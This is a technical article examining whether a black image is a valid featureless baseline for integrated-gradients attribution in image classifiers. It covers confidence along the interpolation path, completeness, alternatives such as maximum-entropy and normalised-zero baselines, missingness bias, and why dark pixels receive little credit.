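# Is a black image a featureless baseline for integrated gradients? The assumption, and how model confidence behaves on the path from black to the image

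## Integrated gradients and the job of the baseline

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining one output of a neural network by attributing it to the input. For a photograph that an image classifier labels "fireboat", IG gives each pixel a signed number, its attribution, which is the amount of the output credited to that pixel. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gave the method its standard form. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as still the most widely used of the methods that add up gradients along a path.

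Integrated gradients needs a second image besides the photograph. This image, called the baseline, is the starting point of the path and is meant to represent the absence of features. For photographs, it is normally all black. Whether a black image can represent the absence of features is less obvious than this practice suggests, and we have to work through the arithmetic to see what depends on it.

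### Scores, confidence and gradients

An image classifier is a function from pixel intensities to one number per class. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has a tutorial on IG that uses Inception V1, a network for the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so 150,528 intensities in all, and returns 1,001 raw scores. A raw score is a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

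p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The probability p_c is the model's confidence in class c. Because every logit enters the denominator, a class's logit and its confidence can move in opposite directions. If two classes have logits of 2 and 1, the first has a confidence of 0.73. If its logit rises to 3 while the second's rises to 4, its confidence drops to 0.27.

One can apply IG to either the confidence or the logit. Sundararajan and colleagues define the network as a function with values between 0 and 1, which fits confidence, while Sarpong and Commey use the logit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, allow both. The choice matters because whether the output rises or falls along a path may depend on which quantity is used.

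The gradient of the output F with respect to a pixel, written ∂F/∂x_i, is the rate at which F changes with the pixel's intensity x_i when all other pixels stay fixed. A gradient of 0.5 means that brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.005. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) motivated its use with the linear case, where a class score is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, so they used the derivative at the image as a local substitute for the weight and displayed the result as a saliency map. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still explains saliency maps this way, with large gradients marking the pixels where a small change would most change the prediction.

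A pixel can matter a great deal even when a small change to it would not. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, which is called saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a saliency map would assign x no importance, even though raising x from 0 to 2 increases the output from 0 to 1.

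This happens in real classifiers too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), a precursor to the 2017 paper, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan examined a photograph that their Inception network labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the classification depended on those regions, they blacked them out and ran the image again. The label stayed the same and the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the classification did not need most of the high-gradient pixels.

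To find out how common the flattening is, they took thirty random ImageNet images, multiplied all the intensities of each by a factor α running from 0 to 1, and plotted the score of the top class. Every curve flattened as α grew, for most images at about α = 0.2, when the picture has a fifth of its brightness. The scores before the softmax and the activations of intermediate layers flattened as well, so the softmax, which squashes large values by design, does not fully explain the effect. Thirty images on a single network is a small sample, but Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, plotted the same kind of curve for the later Inception V4 and also found an early rise followed by a quick levelling off. The point where the curve levels off varies. In the TensorFlow tutorial's fireboat example, the flat stretch begins only around α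 = 0.6, and the final confidence is only about 40%.

### The formula and what it guarantees

IG deals with saturation by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the image. Write x for the image and x' for the baseline. The straight path between them consists of the images x' + α(x − x'), with α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. With a black baseline x' is zero everywhere, so each point of the path is simply αx, the photograph at a fraction α of its brightness. (Black here means zero intensity before any preprocessing. If a network subtracts the average ImageNet colour from its inputs, an array of zeros after that step is a uniform grey.) The attribution of pixel i is

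IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

The integral is the average gradient with respect to the pixel along the path, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value from the baseline to the input. In the one-variable example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in output, whereas the plain gradient gave an attribution of 0.

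Nobody can work out this integral exactly for a deep network. Software replaces it by a sum over m equally spaced points:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x'_i) × (1/m) × Σ_{k=1..m} ∂F(x' + (k/m)(x − x'))/∂x_i

In the example, m = 1 puts the only point at the input itself, and the sum is 0. With five points the sum is 0.8, and with twenty-five it is 0.96. With a black baseline, m = 1 gives the method known as gradient × input, which misses saturated features just as the gradient does. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. According to the TensorFlow tutorial, an accurate result can take thousands.

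How would one know that 5% is the right figure, if nobody can compute the exact integral? The answer is completeness, the property that the attributions add up to the output at the image minus the output at the baseline. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x' + α(x − x')) be the output at position α. By the chain rule, g'(α) is the sum over all pixels of (x_i − x'_i) times the gradient at that position, which is just what IG integrates. Hence

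Σ_i IG_i(x) = ∫₀¹ g'(α) dα = g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x')

The right-hand side takes two runs of the network. If the approximate attributions do not add up to it, m was too small.

The derivation doesn't require a black baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues stress that completeness holds for any baseline, including a white rectangle, random static or a photograph of another boat. The choice of baseline changes the total attribution and how it is divided among the pixels. If the model's confidence is 0.90 on the image, the attributions add up to 0.90 with a baseline whose confidence is 0.00, and to 0.60 with one whose confidence is 0.30. Completeness holds in both cases, so a user whose result passes the completeness check learns that the sum converged, but not whether the baseline was sensible. Wang and colleagues remark more generally that properties like completeness may be necessary for a good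 explanation without being sufficient. The derivation also doesn't require g to rise between its two ends.

Completeness does require some smoothness. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that F be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this is too weak, because some continuous functions, such as Cantor's staircase, climb from 0 to 1 with a derivative of zero almost everywhere. They proved completeness for functions that are Lipschitz (their steepness has an upper limit) and differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. The second condition can fail. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an example in which F is the larger of two inputs and the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two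 inputs are equal along the whole path, so the partial derivatives don't exist there. Software that breaks the tie by a fixed rule still gets the correct total of 1, but the rule determines how that total is split between the inputs. This gap in the mathematics affects any baseline of one uniform intensity, not just black, because such a baseline keeps equal pixels equal along the path.

### The 2017 case for black

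Completeness doesn't determine the baseline, so it has to be chosen on other grounds. Sundararajan and colleagues start from how people assign blame. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they at least implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. IG models that absence with a single input. Sundararajan and colleagues say that most deep networks have a natural candidate, an input "where the prediction is neutral", and that for object recognition it is the black image.

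Their practical advice is stricter than this. They tell developers to check that the baseline has a near-zero score. The F(x') term in the completeness equation is then negligible, so the attributions add up to roughly F(x), which is easier to interpret than a difference between two outputs. They report that the black image meets this condition for image models, but they give no figures.

A near-zero score is not enough to make an image a good baseline. A tiny, carefully designed perturbation to a picture of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant". That image would pass the score check as a baseline for explaining an elephant photograph, but the attributions could contain artefacts of the doctored microscope. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" therefore also calls for the baseline "to convey a complete absence of signal", so that the attributions reflect properties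 of the input alone. The paper gives the example of a black image, which "signifies the absence of objects".

They say an image of pure noise has the same property as a black one, but that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, which is a point about how the heatmap looks. They add that black is a valid input to the network and that humans would intuitively consider it an absence of signal. For text models, their baseline replaces each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model) with a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no valid input. They defend this choice on the ground that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so that unimportance corresponds to zero in the limit. They give no comparable argument about training for black images, so apart from the score check, the case for black rests on human intuition about what an empty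 picture looks like.

The score check is not enough on its own, because it covers only one class at a time. A classifier could assign a black image 0.8 confidence for some class of dark objects and still score it near zero for "elephant". A neutral prediction, a near-zero score and an absence of objects are different conditions, and an image may meet one without the others.

Black is still a common choice. In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) use IG to project a network's internal concepts back onto the pixels of an image. They write that their baseline "simply is a uniformly black image" and go straight on to the formula. *H-Sets* (2026), which studies interactions between groups of pixels, gives a black image or a zero vector as its example of a baseline. Sarpong and Commey confirm that zero is the default in many implementations but call it "often pathological".

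### The confidence curve and the two claims

Fix an image x, a baseline x' and the class c that one wants to explain. The confidence curve is the model's confidence in c as a function of the position on the path:

C(α) = p_c(x' + α(x − x'))

An interior extremum is a local maximum or minimum of this curve strictly between α = 0 and α = 1. An overshoot is an interior value higher than C(1), the confidence at the image itself. Suppose the confidence is 0.001 at black, climbs to 0.95 at α = 0.3 and then falls to 0.80 at the image. The curve has an interior maximum and overshoots by 0.15. If it instead climbs to 0.60, dips to 0.50 and ends at 0.90, it has two interior extrema but no overshoot. A curve that starts near zero and overshoots always has an interior maximum, but the second example shows that a curve can have an interior maximum without overshooting. Where the curve saturates and becomes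 nearly flat, even a tiny wobble counts as an extremum, so the number of extrema is not very informative without their sizes.

The usual reading of IG conflates two claims. The first is that a black image contains no predictive features. The second is that confidence rises steadily from black to the image, meaning C(α) never falls as α increases.

Sundararajan and colleagues assert the first claim in 2017, although they write about signal and objects where later authors write about predictive features. They do not assert the second. They use the word "monotonically" to describe paths whose pixel values move steadily from baseline to input, as they do on any straight path, regardless of how the confidence changes. Their plots from 2016 show scores that rise and then flatten, but they present this as an observation about one network, not as a condition for using the method.

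Later writers stated the first claim more strongly. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes IG as starting from a base image that "contains no information", and gives noise and a completely black image as examples. Sturmfels and colleagues, who otherwise criticize black baselines, describe the network as "predicting essentially nothing" at the baseline.

*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) makes the second claim explicitly and proposes a replacement for black and similar baselines. It argues that the soundness of IG depends on a baseline that represents the absence of predictive features and a path of increasing confidence from there to the image. Formally, for any two positions j ≤ k on the path, the confidence at j should be no greater than the confidence at k, so confidence should be lowest at the baseline and highest at the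 image. The paper credits Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) with proving that a black baseline violates this condition, because the extrema of confidence lie along the path instead of at its ends.

Choi and colleagues argue that confidence should not decrease along the path from black to the image, because later positions are closer to the image. This also assumes that confidence in a class falls with distance from the particular image being explained. Training rewards a classifier for correct labels on its training images, which does not by itself determine the order of its confidence on dimmed copies of one of them. Choi and colleagues offer their idea as an intuition, and it is a natural one, because if black contains nothing and the photograph contains everything, a dim photograph should contain something in between.

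Neither claim implies the other. Black could be featureless and the curve could still overshoot, for instance if dimming a picture hides a cluttered background sooner than it hides the object. Confidence in "fireboat" could also rise without a dip on the path from a photograph of a cat to a photograph of a fireboat, even though the cat photograph is clearly not featureless. A peak partway along the path is therefore direct evidence against only the second claim. Concluding that black contains features requires a further argument about where the peak comes from.

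## What it means for an image to contain no features

Whether a black image is featureless depends on the definition, and writers on integrated gradients use at least four. An image may count as featureless because a person can see nothing in it, because the network gives it a near-zero score for the class being explained, because the network's output favours no class over the others, or because its pixels are missing in the game-theoretic sense, like a player who is not in the game. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) distinguishes baselines that are uninformative for humans, for the dataset and for the model, and notes that the common choices, including black, are mostly uninformative for humans.

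### Nothing for a person to see

A uniformly black image has no edges, textures or objects, so a person would see no features in it. But IG explains a network's output, which can depend on things a person would dismiss. Tan gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black images from white ones, for which a black image is as informative as any input can be.

The example is artificial, but a network tested on Pascal VOC, a collection of labelled photographs, behaved similarly. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) sorted the heatmaps for the "aeroplane" class into clusters, which suggested that the network treated an image border without any structure as evidence for an aeroplane. To check this, the researchers made the photographs square in several ways and compared the "aeroplane" outputs. Filling the border with random pixel values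 lowered the output more than any other treatment. The finding shows that a region in which a person sees nothing can raise a class's score, but it concerns uniform borders around real photographs and doesn't show what a fully black image would do.

### A near-zero score for the explained class

Sundararajan and colleagues ask developers to check this condition, but it is very easy to meet. The confidences for an image add up to one, so at most 100 classes can have a confidence of 0.01 or more. In a network with 1,000 classes, any image therefore scores below 0.01 for at least 900 of them. If the network gives a black image a confidence of 0.90 for one class and spreads the remaining 0.10 evenly, the black image passes the check for the other 999 classes.

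With only two classes, a black image can be a suitable baseline for at most one of them, because a near-zero score for one class forces a high score for the other. Suppose a brain-scan classifier gives a black image 0.03 for "tumour" and 0.97 for "healthy". For a scan that scores 0.95 for "tumour", the attributions add up to 0.92, which looks reasonable. For a scan that scores 0.95 for "healthy", they add up to −0.02, as if the scan contained slightly less evidence of health than the black image.

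A low class score is also a poor measure of whether an image lacks features, because an image can score low by containing strong evidence for something else. Tan trained a convolutional network on MNIST handwritten digits, then lowered a class's logit or confidence with 1,000 steps of gradient descent on the input. Many inputs within the valid pixel range scored lower than the usual "uninformative" fillings. If a lower score meant less information, those fillings would still contain some information. Tan concludes that class scores are the wrong quantity to monitor.

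### An output that favours no class

Tan's replacement is the entropy of the network's output. For confidences p_1 to p_K over K classes, the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is zero when one class has all the confidence and reaches its maximum, log K, when each of the K classes has 1/K. With natural logarithms and 1,000 classes, the maximum is 6.91. The black image in the example above, with 0.90 on a single class, has an entropy of 1.02, so it falls far short of this standard even though it passes the score check for the other 999 classes.

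The maximum entropy baseline is the input with the most evenly spread output:

B = argmax_x H(softmax(f(x)))

Here f(x) is the vector of logits. The search starts from some input, computes the gradient of the entropy with respect to the pixels, moves the pixels a little in that direction and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed. Because the objective doesn't depend on the image being explained, one search per network is enough. Tan also uses a restricted version where all pixels share one value, so the search becomes a scan along a line.

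The reason for this proposal is that nobody had shown black to be uninformative for the model. To see whether entropy predicts a good baseline, Tan first built tables of 10,000 rows in which a known subset of the features determined the label, so the correct attribution was known to be 1 for those features and 0 for the rest. After training a two-layer network to 100% accuracy, Tan ran IG from every baseline value in the valid range and measured the gap to the correct attribution. The gap was smallest at roughly the value where the entropy was largest. Zero, black, white and random baselines all had clearly larger gaps. However, the features in the cases Tan displays take the values 0 and 1, so zero is a real feature value there and an unusually bad choice of baseline.

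MNIST has no correct attributions to compare against, so Tan used a weighted vote of 17 explanation methods instead. For two networks, the baseline that agreed best with the vote almost coincided with the entropy maximum, which lay near zero. For two others, the maximum lay well away from zero, and the best baselines moved in the same direction but matched it less closely. Tan had produced one of these two networks by deliberately shifting the data, but the other was an ordinary, more elaborate convolutional network. This suggests that a fixed fill value works for some networks because their entropy happens to peak near it. However, the vote is a weak reference because IG is one of the 17 methods.

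Tan then scored the baselines by an ablation test, which replaces the pixels with positive attributions and records how far the output moves towards an even spread. Higher is better:

| Baseline | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random heatmap, for comparison | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |
| Black | 0.250 | 0.504 | 0.381 |
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
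| Maximum entropy, one value for all pixels | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, each pixel free | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |

The maximum entropy baselines beat black on all three networks, but the one-value version is barely ahead of zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Gaussian noise scores 0.451, slightly better than either version. The test also favours Tan's proposal because it replaces pixels with the maximum entropy baseline and measures the effect using entropy.

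A more basic difficulty is that an image with features can produce an even output. If a two-class network gives a photograph of a cat beside a dog a confidence of 0.5 for each class, the entropy is at its maximum, but the photograph is full of features whose effects cancel. More than one image may also maximize the entropy. In a linear network, equal logits for 1,000 classes impose 999 conditions on 150,528 pixel intensities. Ignoring the limits on intensity, the solutions span at least 149,529 dimensions if any exist. A deep network isn't linear, but its maximum isn't guaranteed to be unique either. Two searches with different starting points could end at different images, and IG would then divide nearly the same total differently among the pixels.

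Neutrality and a near-zero score can also conflict, depending on the number of classes. A model gives every class the same score on a neutral baseline. With 1,000 classes that score is 0.001, which is near zero, but with two classes it is 0.5, so no image can meet both conditions.

### A player outside the coalition

The strictest meaning of absence comes from cooperative game theory. A cooperative game assigns a value to every coalition (subset of the players). Suppose Ann earns 40 alone at a market stall, Ben earns 20 alone, and together they earn 100. The value without Ben is 40, and nobody has to choose a substitute for him because the game defines a value for Ann alone. To divide the 100, Lloyd Shapley's rule gives each player the average of what they add over all possible orders of arrival. Ann adds 40 if she comes first and 80 if she comes second, so she gets 60 and Ben gets 40.

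IG derives from the Aumann-Shapley value, a version of this rule for games with so many participants that each one is negligible, as in models of large economies. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains that this value credits a group with what is gained by adding more of that group to a coalition. Participation can now be partial. If everyone's participation rises together from none to full, each group's credit is the sum of what a little more of it would add at each stage. In IG, the position α on the path corresponds to the level of participation, and the gradient measures what a little more of a pixel adds.

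The network in the TensorFlow tutorial takes exactly 150,528 numbers as input, and its output is undefined if any one of them is missing. A convolutional layer multiplies neighbouring intensities by weights and adds the results, so leaving out a term is the same as setting that intensity to zero. An absent feature therefore has to be represented by some value, and that value is a measurement like the others. A black pixel means that no light arrived there, which is different from having no measurement.

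Sarpong and Commey list three common ways to define a model's value for a coalition, the set of features treated as present. The first fills in the absent features from a single fixed reference. The second averages over reference values drawn independently of the present features. The third averages over the values the absent features could have, given the present ones. Suppose a model adds two pixels, f = x₁ + x₂, and the two pixels are always equal in the data, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1) with only the first pixel present, the model's value is 1 under the first definition if the reference is black (0), 1.5 under the second, and 2 under the third.

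- With a fixed reference of 0, it is 1 + 0 = 1.
- With an independent draw for the second pixel, it is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.
- Given that the first pixel is 1, the second must be 1 too, and the value is 2.

Only the definition of an absence of features changes each time, while the model and the input stay the same. Nothing inside the model determines which definition is right.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates the problem with a medical model that takes a patient's blood sugar as one of its inputs. The model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. An all-zeros baseline then sets blood sugar to a fatal level and treats that as "no information". Suppose the model's risk score is 0.90 at a blood sugar of zero and 0.10 at a normal level, with everything else equal. For a patient with normal blood sugar, IG assigns the feature −0.80. The number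 is correct as a comparison with a blood sugar of zero, but a doctor who reads it as the effect of knowing the patient's blood sugar would be badly misled. (A patient whose value really was zero would get zero credit for it, the same effect that black pixels suffer with a black baseline.)

A value of zero can carry information. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, and a camera records zero intensity for a night sky or a black cat. Whether black has a neutral effect on a network's output depends on what the network learned from such pictures.

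Vision transformers do allow something like a player leaving. They cut the image into patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and convert each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues deleted parts of an image by dropping their tokens, so they needed no substitute colour. IG can't easily use this method because its path needs intermediate degrees of presence, and a token is either present or absent. For the same reason, Jain and colleagues could not combine token dropping with another explanation method, which adjusts a mask by following gradients and requires mask values between 0 and 1. Dropping tokens also can't remove individual pixels within a patch.

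### What networks predict for blacked-out and black images

If black were a neutral way to represent missing content, a model shown a partly blacked-out photograph should make a prediction that fits the part still visible. Jain and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet validation images with a ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) and a small vision transformer of similar size. They divided each image into 196 patches and removed more and more of them, either at random or in order of a rough measure of importance. For the ResNet they blacked out the patches, and for the transformer they dropped the corresponding tokens.

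The ResNet's predictions drifted towards a few classes unrelated to the pictures, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They also changed quickly when the least important patches were removed first, so the loss of evidence cannot fully explain the change. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones. The transformer with dropped tokens mostly kept its predictions and showed no such drift. The researchers found similar results when they repeated the comparison with a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, an Inception V3 and a VGG-16.

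When a ResNet predicts "crossword puzzle" for a photograph with blacked-out patches, the edges and layout of the patches probably matter more than their colour. A photograph with scattered black squares resembles a crossword, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the masking pattern drives the prediction. Filling the patches with ImageNet's average colour or with random colours produced much the same bias as black, and very large patches produced less of it. IG's path from black has no such patches, because every pixel dims by the same proportion, and the baseline itself has no edges. These results show that blacking out a patch is not a neutral way to delete it, but we can infer little from them about the prediction for a completely black image.

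Experiments by Jain and colleagues show that the effect of black depends on training. When they retrained the ResNet on images with half of the patches blacked out, its predictions became much more stable when patches were removed this way. Retraining doesn't fix explanations of the original network, because the retrained network is a different model.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on brain scans and replaced up to fifteen sixteenths of each image with black patches. The predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when the tumour remained visible, and the shift persisted when the researchers left uncovered the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be. Using a transformer therefore does not by itself prevent this bias when the missing patches are filled with black. Jain and colleagues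 had found that, on ImageNet, transformers given blacked-out patches were less biased than ResNets but more biased than transformers with dropped tokens.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class before and after the ablation. If q_k is the share of clean images assigned to class k and r_k the share of ablated ones, the bias is

D = Σ_k r_k log(r_k / q_k)

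D is zero when ablation doesn't change the share of predictions each class receives. If a two-class network predicts "healthy" for half of the clean scans and 90% of the ablated ones, D is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The researchers then reduced the bias by fitting a single linear layer on top of the frozen network's logits. They infer that the bias is often a superficial distortion of the output, but say other models may be harder to correct.

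This measure does not work for fully black images. They are all identical, so the network assigns them all to the same class, even if that class scores only slightly higher than the others. The shares of predicted classes would look maximally biased whether the output were confident or almost even across classes. Judging a fully black baseline requires the confidences themselves.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, come closer to that. They study detectors that should reject inputs containing none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and their tests include plain black images. The simplest detector accepts an image if the network's confidence in its top class exceeds a threshold, chosen so that 95% of ImageNet images pass. For a vision transformer and two versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, this detector rejected every black image. The test set has 400 black images of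 different sizes, but they should all be the same input after resizing, so this is effectively one trial per network.

The rejections mean that none of the three networks classified black with ordinary confidence. This is evidence against the extreme case, in which a black image gets 0.90 on a single class, but it is far from showing that black is neutral. Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which the threshold is 38% for both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. A class with 37% would be below that threshold but still have 370 times its share under an even output, so black could be rejected and still be a poor baseline for the class it favours.

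Detectors that use the activations just before the logits gave a different result. One, based on the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's activations lie from those typical of the training classes. Another, ViM, combines activations with logits. For both ConvNeXt versions, both detectors accepted all the black images. For the vision transformer, both rejected black images, but ViM accepted all the white ones. So for some networks, a black image gives no class high confidence but still produces activations that these detectors cannot distinguish from those of a real photograph, which means that low top confidence doesn't establish that the network has detected nothing.

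### Black is not the same as a tensor of zeros

Some baselines that users call black are grey. Many ImageNet networks expect normalised inputs. The software scales each intensity to between 0 and 1, subtracts the dataset's mean for that colour channel and divides by its standard deviation. The usual means are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue, and the usual deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. For a black pixel the red value becomes (0 − 0.485) / 0.229 = −2.12. In full:

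| Image | Intensities before normalisation | Values the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | −2.12, −2.04, −1.80 |
| Tensor of zeros | 0.485, 0.456, 0.406 | 0, 0, 0 |
| White | 1, 1, 1 | 2.25, 2.43, 2.64 |

After normalisation, a tensor (the array that holds the image) whose entries are all zero represents the dataset's mean colour, a slightly warm mid-grey, rather than black. A user who accepts the common default baseline of zero therefore explains the image relative to grey.

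Using the zero tensor instead of black as the baseline changes both factors in the IG formula. Consider a pixel with a red intensity of 0.6, which normalisation turns into 0.50. Its change from the zero tensor is 0.50, but its change from black is 2.62, over five times as large. The gradients also differ, because the two paths pass through different images. Halfway along the path from black, the photograph is at half brightness and the pixel has an intensity of 0.30. Halfway along the path from the zero tensor, the photograph has full average brightness but half contrast, and the pixel has an intensity of 0.54. A confidence curve measured on one path therefore can't be used for the other.

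IG attributions depend on which image the path starts from, but not on the units of the pixel values. If the baseline is the same physical image, the attributions are identical whether they are computed before or after normalisation. Dividing the intensities by 0.229 divides the pixel's change by 0.229 and multiplies the gradient by 0.229, so their product stays the same.

Tan distinguishes a zero baseline from a black one. The MNIST inputs run from −0.42 to 2.82 after scaling, so zero is a dark grey at about 13% of full brightness, and the table of scores above lists it separately from black. Tan defines black as the lowest value in the image to be explained, which may not be quite black for a colour photograph. The distinction also settles part of an older dispute. Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer so that its outputs stayed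 the same. IG's explanation changed with a zero baseline but not with a black one, which they took as evidence against the zero baseline. Tan replies that the comparison was unfair because the black baseline had shifted with the data and the zero baseline had not. Shifting the zero baseline by the same constant restored the original explanation.

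## Why dark pixels receive little or no credit

A black baseline affects the attributions even if the network detects no features in a black image. The factor (x_i − x'_i) in the IG formula becomes the pixel's own intensity, so a pixel that is black in the photograph gets an attribution of exactly 0, no matter how large its gradient is.

Leaving the factor out would break completeness. As *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains, the factor is the rate at which the pixel changes along the path. A black pixel stays black all the way from the black image to the photograph, so none of the change in output can come from a change in that pixel.

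A nearly black pixel can receive credit, but only a little unless its average gradient is large. A pixel with an intensity of 0.02 needs an average gradient 40 times as large as a pixel with an intensity of 0.80 to get the same attribution. In a colour photograph, this applies to each channel separately. A pure red pixel with the values (0.80, 0, 0) can get credit only through its red channel, even if the network also responds to the lack of green and blue.

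A dark pixel can still get a lot of credit if the output rises steeply at low intensities. Suppose the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − 10x), where x is the pixel's intensity. It climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.1 and then stays flat. For a pixel at 0.2, the gradient is 10 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 5, so the attribution is 0.2 × 5 = 1, the whole change in output.

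Sarpong and Commey incorrectly write that, with a zero baseline, every dark pixel receives an attribution of magnitude |x_i · ∂f/∂x_i|. That is the magnitude of gradient × input, which uses the gradient at the image, whereas their own formula for IG uses the average gradient along the path. In this example, the gradient at the image is 0 for the pixel at 0.2, so their expression gives 0 where IG gives 1. Both methods give an exactly black pixel zero attribution, but they can differ for any other pixel, dark or bright.

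Wang and colleagues report that IG with a zero baseline exactly equals gradient × input if the model is nonnegatively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying the input by any α ≥ 0 multiplies the output by α. The gradient is then the same all along the path, so its average equals its value at the image. The logits of a ReLU network have this property if no layer adds a constant, but typical image classifiers do add constants. Confidence can't have this property, because a probability can't keep growing in proportion to the input. The zero baseline here is a zero input to the network, which for normalised images is a mid-grey.

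### A detector for darkness

Consider a model with a single pixel and the score f(x) = 5 − 5x. The score is 5 when the pixel is black and 0 when it is white, so the model detects darkness. Its gradient is −5 everywhere. If the pixel is black (x = 0), the attribution depends on the baseline as follows:

- From black, it is (0 − 0) × (−5) = 0.
- From mid-grey, it is (0 − 0.5) × (−5) = 2.5.
- From white, it is (0 − 1) × (−5) = 5.

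All three results satisfy completeness because the baselines score 5, 2.5 and 0. Black is the feature this detector detects, so the black baseline already has the full score of 5, which leaves nothing to attribute.

A nearly black pixel gets an attribution with a misleading sign. At x = 0.1 the score is 4.5, close to the maximum, but the attribution with a black baseline is 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. Someone who reads negative values as evidence against the class would conclude that this pixel counts against darkness. With a white baseline, the same pixel gets +4.5.

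The score check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend would rule out black here, but it doesn't catch every case. For example, a model with two input pixels could have the score f = x₁(1 − x₂), which is high when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark, as at the edge of a white patch on a black animal. The image (1, 0) has the maximum score of 1.

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Attribution of the bright pixel | Attribution of the dark pixel |
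|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The black and white images both score zero, so both pass the check, but the black baseline gives all the credit to the bright pixel and the white baseline gives it all to the dark one. A dark pixel can therefore get no credit even when the black image contains no evidence for the class. Since the total is fixed, the bright pixel next to it gets that credit instead.

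### Dark objects in published heatmaps

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the best-known example, a photograph of a killer whale. Inception V4 labels it correctly, but the IG heatmap from a black baseline doesn't highlight the black parts of the animal. The article attributes this to how little those pixels differ from the baseline, and lets readers test the explanation on another image by choosing the baseline colour. Pixels of the chosen colour drop out of the heatmap, even if they belong to the main object. The network and the photograph stay the same when the colour changes, so the gap must come from the baseline.

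*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) also used an Inception V4 network and found that IG from black failed to highlight black pixels. The example heatmaps in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) mostly miss objects made up of dark pixels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the example of a black camera, whose black pixels very likely contribute to the label "camera" but can't receive any credit.

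In images of handwritten digits, most pixels are black. *IG2* (2024) notes that with a black baseline, no pixel outside the digit's strokes gets an attribution, and calls the explanation incomplete for that reason. Empty space can matter for telling digits apart, since a 3 differs from an 8 mainly by the black gaps on its left side.

In medical images, dark areas can be what a doctor is looking for. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish melanoma from two other kinds of skin lesion. They rejected a black baseline because black is strongly associated with melanoma, and argued that the difference between the lesion and the baseline would go to zero, leaving the lesion with no importance. They based this argument on the formula and showed heatmaps only for two kinds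 of random baseline. The argument also overstates the effect for brown lesions. A pixel with values (0.40, 0.25, 0.20) has a factor of 0.40 in its red channel, half that of a skin pixel with a red value of 0.80. The worry about melanoma is still reasonable, because a network that uses darkness as evidence of melanoma would behave much like the one-pixel detector.

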